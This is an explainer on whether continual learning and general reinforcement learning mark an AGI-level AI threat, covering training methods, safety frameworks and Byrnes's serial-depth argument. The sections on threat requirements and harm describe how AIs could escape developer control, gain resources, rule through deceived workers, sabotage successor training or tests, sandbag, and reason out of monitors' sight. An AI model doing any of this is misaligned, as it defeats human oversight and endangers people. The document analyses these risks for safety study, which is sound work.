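# Continual learning and general reinforcement learning as signs of an AGI-level AI threat

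## What are continual learning, general reinforcement learning and an AGI-level threat?

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after its main training has ended, without losing what it could do before. General reinforcement learning is the ability to become deeply skilled in almost any domain through trial and feedback, without people building a training task for each skill. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have at most the beginnings of either ability. Some forecasters think this is why these models do not yet endanger humanity as a whole. They would take the arrival of both abilities as a sign of an AGI-level threat, meaning an AI or group of AIs able to disempower or kill humanity without continued human help. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that matches people at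 most kinds of intellectual work.) Other researchers disagree, in fair part because people use the same words for different things.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training then adjusts them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Formally, the procedure looks for weights θ that minimize the sum of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the training text, where x_t is the token at position t. The network learns some accounting and chemistry, even though the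 formula includes neither, because they help it predict the text.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the next stage, post-training, as a pipeline. The developer first tunes the model on examples of good answers, then puts it through one or more rounds of reinforcement learning. The rewards come from human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), from an automatic check of the answer. Work on improving models is increasingly concentrated on this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news item on that year's International AI Safety Report.

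Each new round of training alters weights on which older abilities depend. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. In large models, the loss is far from total. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher who has worked on the problem, argues that training pipelines that move through very different kinds of data would not work if it were.

Then the developer releases the model, and the weights stop changing. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from Transformer, an online publication about AI, points out that telling the model it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

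### Six months in the same job

Employers often say that a new hire is not worth the cost until six months or more into the job, a remark Dwarkesh Patel discusses in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Suppose a graduate and a language model start on the same day in the accounts department of a firm that makes pumps.

In the first week the model is well ahead: it can explain a tax rule the graduate has never seen and draft the month-end report in minutes. By the end of the sixth month, the graduate has learned that one supplier sends every invoice twice, that the warehouse books returns under the wrong code in busy weeks, and that the finance director distrusts any forecast without last year's figures beside it. She has also become quicker and surer at closing the books, in ways she could not fully write down. If the firm runs the model in the simplest way, it starts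 every session with the same weights it had on that Monday, and nothing carries over from the dozens of times it has processed the duplicate invoices.

*Continual Learning Bench* measures whether a system learns from one task to the next, using test tasks in six fields from software engineering to disease forecasting. The tasks share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that a system can discover only if it carries information between tasks.

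### Four things people call continual learning

Few firms would run a model that learns nothing from use, and people have used the name "continual learning" for several quite different methods of making a model learn. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, offers a notation that helps distinguish them. A system after turn t of session s has an internal state z_{s,t}, and its answer to an input x is treated as a draw from the probability distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x). In a frozen system the state stays at z_{0,0}, so the same question has the same distribution of answers on the first day and after six months. In a system that learns, experience changes z. The methods differ in which part of z changes and how long the change lasts.

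The simplest option is to give the model longer inputs. A model can adapt to the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take in at once, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect ends with the session. Context windows have become large. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens. In Patel's account, optimists therefore ask why the whole six months could not fit into the window. One million tokens spread over 130 working days is about 7,700 a day. Transformer equates two million tokens with roughly 25 novels, so the daily allowance is about a tenth of a novel. That is ample for a diary of the accounts department but probably too little for its invoices, emails and spreadsheets.

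Stored notes outlast the session. The model writes to a file or database, and its harness (the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its input) brings the relevant notes back later. The weights still do not change. This works well for the supplier who bills twice, because everything worth keeping fits in one line of text. Skill is harder to write down. The research organisation Epoch AI had three leading models play an obscure card-driven board game up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found almost no sign of improvement, and the models stayed far below an expert human's 20 points out of 21. In October 2026 Epoch AI added that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers have since banned. A current model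 can therefore find a winning trick, but it is unclear how much practice contributed. Other set-ups do show gains from experience. Doubao (2026), the AI team at ByteDance, reports that agents improved from feedback within single twelve-hour runs.

In periodic retraining, the developer gathers new data, trains the model further and releases a new version. Transformer describes this as retraining on everything old plus everything new, which overstates how much old data is needed. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old when the experimenters mixed in a little of the original data and adjusted the pace of training. In the pump firm, a new version might arrive in the fourth month. It would handle spreadsheets better but contain nothing about the warehouse's return codes unless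 the firm's records had gone into the training. Researchers define continual learning differently, so they disagree about whether periodic retraining counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases because the system does not adapt by itself to its own experience. Hou and colleagues count repeated updates to released models as a continual-learning problem in its own right.

Weight updates in each running copy come closest to what happened to the graduate. The copy in the accounts department would change its own weights as it worked, and after six months it would differ from the copy in the firm next door. Laboratory versions of this exist. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and, in its best session, raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2%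 to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, so the changes did not accumulate, and no one had replicated the result by publication. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still ranks lifelong memory at scale, without full retraining, among the central open problems of model design.

The definition at the start of this section requires lasting gains without loss of older abilities, whatever the mechanism. Notes could meet it in principle, but a weight update that badly damages older abilities would not. Learning that changes the weights, whether at the developer or in each copy, is called weight-based continual learning. Classical research focused on this narrower kind and defined its aim precisely. A model is given tasks 1 to k in order, and while it fits task k, it must keep the sum of its expected errors on all k tasks low, with little or no access to the earlier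 data. The broader usage still seems justified, because different jobs need different mechanisms. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompting, supervised training, reinforcement learning and context compression on the same sequences of tasks. It concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability", since some changes in the world require new weights, while outside software can handle others.

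### Reinforcement learning, skill by skill and in general

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a number that scores the outcome. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[r_1 + r_2 + …], in practice by making actions that led to high rewards more probable. In a language model, the weights determine the policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token or a longer step such as a call to a spreadsheet program, and the reward often comes only at the end, when a checker scores the finished work.

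To train the pump firm's model to reconcile accounts by this method, someone has to build an environment with ledgers containing planted errors, a working copy of the accounting software, and a program that marks the result. The model then makes thousands of attempts. It may become excellent at reconciliation without getting any better at persuading a late payer to settle. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build such environments to teach models skills like navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He objects that people do not need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. The graduate got good at chasing late payers over perhaps thirty telephone calls, without a simulator or a score.

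A system with general reinforcement learning would not need a supply chain of purpose-built training environments. It would find or create its own practice for an unfamiliar kind of work, judge its results well enough to improve, and reach the depth of skill that now requires such an environment. Patel thinks the large AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce this general ability to learn and solve problems. He regards whether it will as an open empirical question.

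A model can be capable of continual learning without general reinforcement learning, or the reverse. It might learn every habit of the accounts department it works in and remain a mediocre negotiator. Another model might master any skill its developer chose before release, but retain nothing from six months at work.

### AGI-level threat and misuse

Being useful in an accounts department is far from being a danger to humanity, and different kinds of danger are easy to confuse. One of the three areas of risk in the International AI Safety Report 2026 is misuse by people. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Misuse could become very harmful, but it still depends on people to pick the target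 and keep the operation going, and it tends to stop when the police arrest them.

An AGI-level threat is one that an AI, or a group of AIs, could carry through against opposition even after every human helper had dropped out. The threat would still be AGI-level if a person deliberately launched the system, as long as the system could finish without that person. A hostile AI that needed willing engineers at every stage would not be an AGI-level threat, however much damage it did. A model with fixed weights and no general reinforcement learning might therefore be a serious danger in the hands of criminals but not an AGI-level threat.

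### What a marker can be

A marker is an ability whose arrival people take as a sign of danger. The word covers three different claims.

- A necessary marker is one without which the threat cannot exist. Its absence is then reassuring, while its arrival proves little by itself.
- A sufficient marker brings the threat with it. Its arrival is an alarm, and its absence gives no comfort, since the threat might come by another road.
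- An early warning only shifts the odds: the threat is more likely to follow soon if the ability has appeared than if it has not.

Arguments about AI often confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Someone shows that a system without continual learning would be too limited to take over, and readers conclude that a system with it could. Or a company releases something it calls continual learning, no disaster follows, and critics conclude that the ability never mattered, when they have refuted only the claim that it was sufficient. Two abilities can also be sufficient together even if neither is alone. Continual learning and general reinforcement learning both come in degrees, so a forecaster who uses either as a marker has to specify how much of it would count.

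Evidence that AI could achieve or change a lot without continual learning does not show that it could do without human help altogether. The essay on the real problems of continual learning grants that the ability is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal, since language models have produced new mathematical insights without it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger quoted in Transformer, expects models to have a transformational impact even if they remain without it.

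Continual learning is an early warning that would also weaken other warnings. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release and assume that the released model stays the same. Epoch AI notes that a system able to learn on the job could acquire such abilities after release, too late for those tests to catch them.

Some forecasters think an AGI-level threat requires both continual learning and general reinforcement learning, and that continual learning alone would affect the economy more than it would increase the danger. Others think existing methods will suffice. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, also in Transformer, expects scaling up current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Patel thinks continual learning is the bottleneck and will come slowly. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates in Sequoia Capital's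 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company to build a different kind of system that never stops learning.

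## What would an AI have to be able to do to pose an AGI-level threat?

One way to identify the abilities an AGI-level threat requires is to work backward from the outcome, in which people are dead or no longer decide what happens to them, and the AIs keep operating. That outcome lasts only if the machines the AIs run on keep working and nobody takes back control.

### Working back from the outcome

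Computers wear out, and data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Suppose the firm that hired the graduate makes coolant pumps for data centres. If its staff had died or walked out, AIs would have to cast the pump housings, work out why one batch of seals leaks, and repair a lathe that only one retired fitter understood. They would have to do similar work at the firm's suppliers, and at power stations, mines and chip factories. Even with enough robots for the physical work, the AIs would have to learn a lot of unwritten know-how on the job. Most of these jobs would also have no ready-made training environment. Running industry without people therefore seems to require both continual learning and general reinforcement learning.

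AIs that couldn't do all the work they depended on might still take power by keeping people at work. Officers who seize a government rarely know how to run the waterworks, but they don't need to, because the staff keep doing it. AIs could likewise rule through frightened or deceived workers and leave the skilled work to them. On the strict definition, such AIs would not yet be an AGI-level threat, since the workers could bring them down by stopping work. But strikes against armed rulers are hard to organise and often fail.

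The AIs would first have to win, probably over months or years, against governments and companies that could cut network links, change the checks on bank transfers and learn from each encounter. An AI with fixed weights that keeps good notes could record every new check. It would have more trouble becoming a better strategist, much as the models that took notes on a board game hardly improved at playing it. In a long contest, the AIs would also need some expertise in fields such as diplomacy, where no program can grade their answers.

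Getting the first resources is less demanding. Fraud, theft and paid online work require skills that models already have to some degree. Escaping a developer's control takes programming and hacking, which are well suited to RLVR because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in a wide range of well-defended targets. With suitable tools and access, it can do this without a human directing each step.

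| What the AIs would have to do | What it calls for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Get out of the developer's control and keep running | Neither ability | Developers can train programming and hacking before release |
| Gain money, computers and access | Neither ability | Existing skills go a long way |
| Keep those resources and pursue a plan for years against opposition | Learning after deployment, and some deep skill in new domains | Opponents change their methods, and much of the work has no answer key |
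| Handle a situation no one trained them for | Neither if it passes quickly; both if it lasts and a rough solution fails | A clever improvisation can settle an emergency but not run a broken chip factory |
| Run or replace the industry that supports them | Both abilities | Thousands of trades depend on unwritten local knowledge |

These entries describe what each task demands, but they do not prove that an AI without the two abilities must fail. Pretraining may already have given models more skill at repairing lathes than anyone has tested for. The learning could also happen across a series of models, if AIs did the research that produced their successors. The last row applies only to an AI that needs to outlast humanity. An AI able to kill everyone would meet the definition of an AGI-level threat even if it stopped running a month later.

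### What the official thresholds cover

Official accounts mostly start from types of harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to AI Governance Tracker's digest of the findings, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current systems lack the full capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. For example, models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and some find loopholes in the tests, neither of which requires learning after deployment.

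Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and two that bear on an AGI-level threat. One of the latter two concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system crosses this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects systems used inside AI companies to meet these conditions first, since they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

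The other threshold is automated research and development, which Anthropic for now assesses only in AI. Its models would cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They would also cross it if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend pointed to further acceleration. Doubled speed means two years' normal progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, they would instead produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier form of this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

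Anthropic does not mention continual learning in the policy. It may be implied, since a model that permanently replaced a whole research staff would have to learn as new colleagues do, or have some substitute for that learning. A threshold based on results applies to a dangerous system however its developer built it, but it gives little warning. A model could begin to learn on the job a year before it replaced any researchers without crossing any threshold.

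Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the levels of this ability it had considered required its next tier of safeguards. This fits the first row of the table, since an AI has to escape to become an AGI-level threat but may still be weak after it does.

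OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI thinks the last of these could create new challenges for human control. Continual learning is not a tracked category. A separate group of research categories covers risks that OpenAI understands less well or cannot yet evaluate properly. These include autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and preventing shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). So OpenAI was still working out how to test for several of the abilities closest to an AGI-level threat.

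OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a risk category, but critics find its threshold hard to apply. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that outside organisations examined GPT-5.5 for biological, cyber and sandbagging risks but not for self-improvement. The post also raises the question of what would distinguish a "superhuman research-scientist" from a model that is already superhuman at narrow tasks. OpenAI says that "fully autonomous RSI", or recursive self-improvement, "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Without an agreed measure or an outside evaluator, people outside OpenAI have to take this largely on trust.

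Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came near the Critical cyber level. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a newer proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a system that fully shared human intentions could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people understand. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations.

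Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})), the exponential of the average pretraining loss per token. A lower value means better prediction. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would probably also miss continual learning and general reinforcement learning. A copy of a model that spent six months mastering the work of a chip factory would not necessarily predict ordinary text any better, so detecting these abilities would depend mostly on the other evaluations.

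Gaps in these policies matter outside the companies too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that frameworks like these have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. It adds an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks. A publicly deployed model that kept learning might become significantly more capable without a new deployment that would trigger the extra analysis.

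### A score for likeness to a human mind

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a well-known attempt to define the term, counts continual learning as a separate ability. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results by working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI.

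| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
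| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned recently | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The questions test everyday tasks, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier or laying out a balance sheet by a standard explained that week. A graduate accountant could easily do the second. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and searches of outside documents as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the missing ability and do not scale to weeks of experience. They suggest that a real solution might be an add-on module that keeps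 adjusting the model's weights.

These totals date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The definition consists of task descriptions that people grade by hand, so different graders may also reach different totals for the same system. In the companion article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage needed one breakthrough comparable in size to the first reasoning models of 2024. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. *Continual Learning*, a researcher's essay on the same scores, argues instead that no confident date is possible, because two zeros in a row give no trend to extend. That is a fair warning about the scores, but they leave out some evidence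 from laboratory results on memory and weight updates.

Adding up scores on the ten abilities can make a system look more complete than it is. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, observes that a system could collect nine points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the plain average for this reason and proposes an alternative based on the generalised mean, M_p = ((x_1^p + … + x_n^p)/n)^(1/p), where each x is the score on one ability. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Lower values of p give weak abilities more influence. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any single score is zero,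 so GPT-5 gets 0% because it has a zero on at least one ability.

Neither way of averaging was designed to measure danger. A model that cannot keep a musical beat loses points for hearing, but that does not make it safer. The definition also leaves out much of what is in the table of requirements. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory domains that are part of the underlying psychology. Some of these would matter a great deal in a pump factory. The definition also deliberately omits specialised professional know-how. Its closest test of learning by trial and feedback is a card-sorting task in which the system has to infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The task is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 did not get it.

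Even a full score for memory storage would be weak evidence of the kind of continual learning that matters here. The essay *Continual Learning* points out that a system can store and retrieve experiences without getting better at anything. Most of the storage tests measure recall, so a model with a reliable database might pass them and still be no better at closing a company's books in June than it was in January.

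Even a perfect total would not show that an AI poses an AGI-level threat. It would describe a very capable educated adult, and no such person can overthrow humanity alone. An AI is different because it or its owner can run thousands of copies at once, which the score does not measure. Hendrycks and colleagues treat danger separately from AGI and list several strategically important kinds of AI, some of which could arrive before or after it. One is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. These capacities cover the middle of the table of requirements, but tests of the ten abilities do not measure them directly.

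### Serious harm without either ability

The same list supports the main objection to using the two abilities as markers, which is that an AI can do enormous harm without them. The list includes an AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and one that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids and financial systems. Neither description includes learning on the job. Astra, as OpenAI describes it, is already close to the second. In 2026, AI agents whose weights were fixed while they worked took unauthorised actions against real organisations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites one such case, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, as a sign of growing risk.

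Defenders of the markers can reply that harm of this sort falls short of an AGI-level threat, and events so far support them. People noticed the incidents and changed what the models were allowed to do. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. An AGI-level threat would have had to get past such measures and the ones that followed. The incidents are good evidence for the first two rows of the table, where neither ability is needed, but they provide very little evidence about the rows on lasting opposition and industry. They are also a biased sample, because people only know about the cases that somebody caught.

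The reply is weaker against a fast attack, because it assumes a long contest in which the AI has to keep up with opponents who learn. An AI with fixed weights that could release several lethal pathogens at once might not need to keep up with anyone, and the definition does not require it to survive. Killing everyone this way would still be very difficult. The pathogens would have to be made and spread, and isolated or resistant survivors would probably remain, so the AI would face a long contest after all. But the difficulty depends on biology and the world's defences, and it could change without any progress in continual learning.

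Sabotage is the more awkward case. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems requires only moderate autonomy, together with trust and access. A model with fixed weights that helped to train its successor might pass on a hidden goal, or tamper with the tests meant to reveal one. The model could not itself disempower anyone, so the reply holds by definition. But the catastrophe would come later, from a system that had the missing abilities, and by then the best chance to prevent it might have passed. A government or company that relaxed its controls because a model lacked continual learning would be doing so while those controls could still work.

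## Can a model with fixed weights learn something new from its context?

Anyone who worries less about language models because they lack continual learning has to assume that a context window is a poor substitute for it. Models can already read a million tokens at once and write notes for later sessions. If a model could master a new field just by reading and writing, it could do the on-the-job learning needed for a long contest with humanity without any change to its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues, with fair confidence, that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argued that they can't replace weight updates for the learning he thinks matters most, building up knowledge that nobody has yet written down.

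### What a frozen imitator would have to imitate

Byrnes starts from systems that plainly keep learning. One is the deep Q-network of 2013, which learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Its weights θ determine an estimate Q(s, a; θ) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After a move that brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, the system computes how far off its estimate was:

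δ = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In simplified form, the learning algorithm then changes θ to θ + αδ∇_θQ(s, a; θ), a small step that brings the estimate closer to what happened. One step has almost no effect, but after millions of them, a network that began by pressing buttons at random plays Breakout well, without having seen anyone else play. Each step starts from the weights the last one left, so there is no obvious way to skip steps.

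Now suppose someone records the whole course of this training, trains a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict the learner's next move, then fixes the transformer's weights and lets it play. It may well copy the play in the recording. But Byrnes thinks it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than the learner ever had, even if all those moves fitted into its context. The learner stored its progress by changing its weights, whereas the frozen transformer would have to reconstruct that progress in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

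An ideal imitator could do it. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every possible program, would eventually find the Q-learning program and run it, but it needs unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only through computations a transformer can perform, and Byrnes doubts that any of them comes close to millions of updates of a different network. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few updates, and that a language model can imitate a person who has just spent a month on an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not well enough to carry on for years in a field that is absent from its training data.

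The claim so far is about imitation, but Byrnes also holds a stronger view, that no form of meta-learning will produce real continual learning in a model with fixed weights. Meta-learning means training a system so that it learns better afterwards, and it includes RLVR. He argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of a large learning algorithm lead is to run those steps and actually change the weights.

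That is a good argument against exact copying, but a useful learner only has to become good at the game, not end up exactly where the Q-network would have. It might improve by another method that stores its progress differently. The graduate at the pump firm learned from her manager without reproducing the manager's brain. To rule out all meta-learning, Byrnes needs a further reason to think that a context can't hold the relevant kind of knowledge.

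Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from either claim that language models are stupid or that they can't become superintelligent. His argument doesn't cover systems that change their own weights as they work.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes also argues from a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices and vectors, which are tables and lists of numbers) and everything that depends on it from the training data, then trains a model on the rest. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and asks it hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or asks it to take the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

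The concept of an eigenvector shows why. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only stretches, shrinks or flips, so that Av = λv for some number λ. If A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and v is (1, 1), then both entries of Av are 2 + 1 = 3, and λ is 3. A model could probably do this calculation after reading the definition once. Recognising that a question about vibrating bridges involves eigenvectors is much harder, because it takes a working grasp of matrices, multiplication and a dozen related ideas. The textbook explains each of these ideas in terms of the others, so most sentences in the later chapters relate terms that a newcomer doesn't understand.

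A student can get through the books because she changes as she reads. By the time she reaches chapter five, she understands the words from chapter one. Byrnes considers her notes almost incidental, because if she could send them back to herself before the course began, her earlier self would still need weeks of study. For every token the model writes, it has to interpret the books and its own notes with the weights it started with, so Byrnes thinks the notes are "gobbledygook" to it as well.

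By his account, nobody had run this experiment. The result would be hard to interpret anyway. Linear algebra is used throughout physics, statistics, economics and computer graphics, and a model trained without any of these subjects might fail because it was weak in general. One could instead train a model only on text from before the 1850s, when Arthur Cayley worked out the algebra of matrices, but far less of that text exists.

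As indirect evidence, Byrnes notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worst on unusual private codebases whose many interlocking parts appear nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his theory, but they also have more ordinary explanations. More data would help almost any learner, and experienced human programmers struggle with unusual private codebases too.

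### Counting the steps

The argument depends on serial depth, the number of computations that have to happen one after another. A transformer is a stack of layers. During one pass, information about each token only moves up the stack, and each layer can also take in information about earlier tokens from the layer below. If understanding eigenvectors from scratch took 200 dependent steps, each the size one layer can perform, a model with 80 layers couldn't do it in a single pass, no matter how many textbooks were in its context.

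The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has worked out how little a longer input helps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* breaks each layer down into elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers into one. For a standard transformer the longest chain of such operations is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, n is the length of the input in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, d = 8,192 and an input of 1,024 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 6,320. An input 1,024 times as long raises it to 80 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 7,120, about 13% more. A shelf of textbooks gives the model much more to read and hardly any more steps in which to understand it.

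Byrnes's main critic in the online discussion replied that written reasoning removes this limit. After each pass the model chooses a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass and can carry forward a conclusion reached in the top layer. Over T tokens, the longest possible chain grows from L layer steps to L × T. With 80 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that is 800,000 steps. The model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation that suits it, and build the next idea on that explanation.

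However, only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The top layer in the example holds 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each for that position, or 131,072 bits, which is nearly 8,000 times as much. This limit is less severe than it looks, because mathematicians also pass on their discoveries in words, and all of linear algebra fits on a shelf of books. Byrnes thinks the difference between people and models lies in what they can do with the words they read.

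He answers the critic that written reasoning only adds pages to the textbook. At each step of an 800,000-step chain, the model still has a single pass in which to understand the pages so far well enough to add something useful. If no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered a matrix, writing more text wouldn't help.

A forward pass doesn't have to capture the whole subject to add a useful token, so the argument's premise is doubtful, though its logic holds. The pass may only need to apply one definition to one line. A model can split a chain of 200 steps into ten stretches of 20, with a sentence between them, if each intermediate result fits into a sentence. Results in calculations and proofs often fit, but a feel for which approach is worth trying usually doesn't. Limited serial depth is therefore a serious handicap for learning that is hard to put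 into words, and a much smaller one for other learning.

Developers can also change the limit. In a looped transformer, the same layers run several times before the model produces a token, which multiplies the depth of that part by the number of loops. A model that passes its internal numbers from step to step without turning them into words can go much deeper still. Redwood Research tracks these designs because they let a model do more reasoning that people can't read. By Redwood's measure, no openly available model that reasons in written text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Redwood adds that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, though public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed. Byrnes grants that a network with a large enough internal state could in principle run a whole learning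 algorithm internally, but he doubts that training would find such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it.

### Can the cache do the work of new weights?

Words aren't the only thing a model carries forward. For every token it has read, each layer keeps a key and a value, two lists of numbers, in what engineers call the key-value cache. To process a new token, the layer computes a query q, compares it with each stored key k_i, and adds up the values v_i in proportion to how well their keys match:

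output = Σ_i softmax_i(q · k_i / √D) v_i

D is the length of the key, and softmax turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1. The critic argued that, for the next token, changing this cache differs little in principle from changing the weights.

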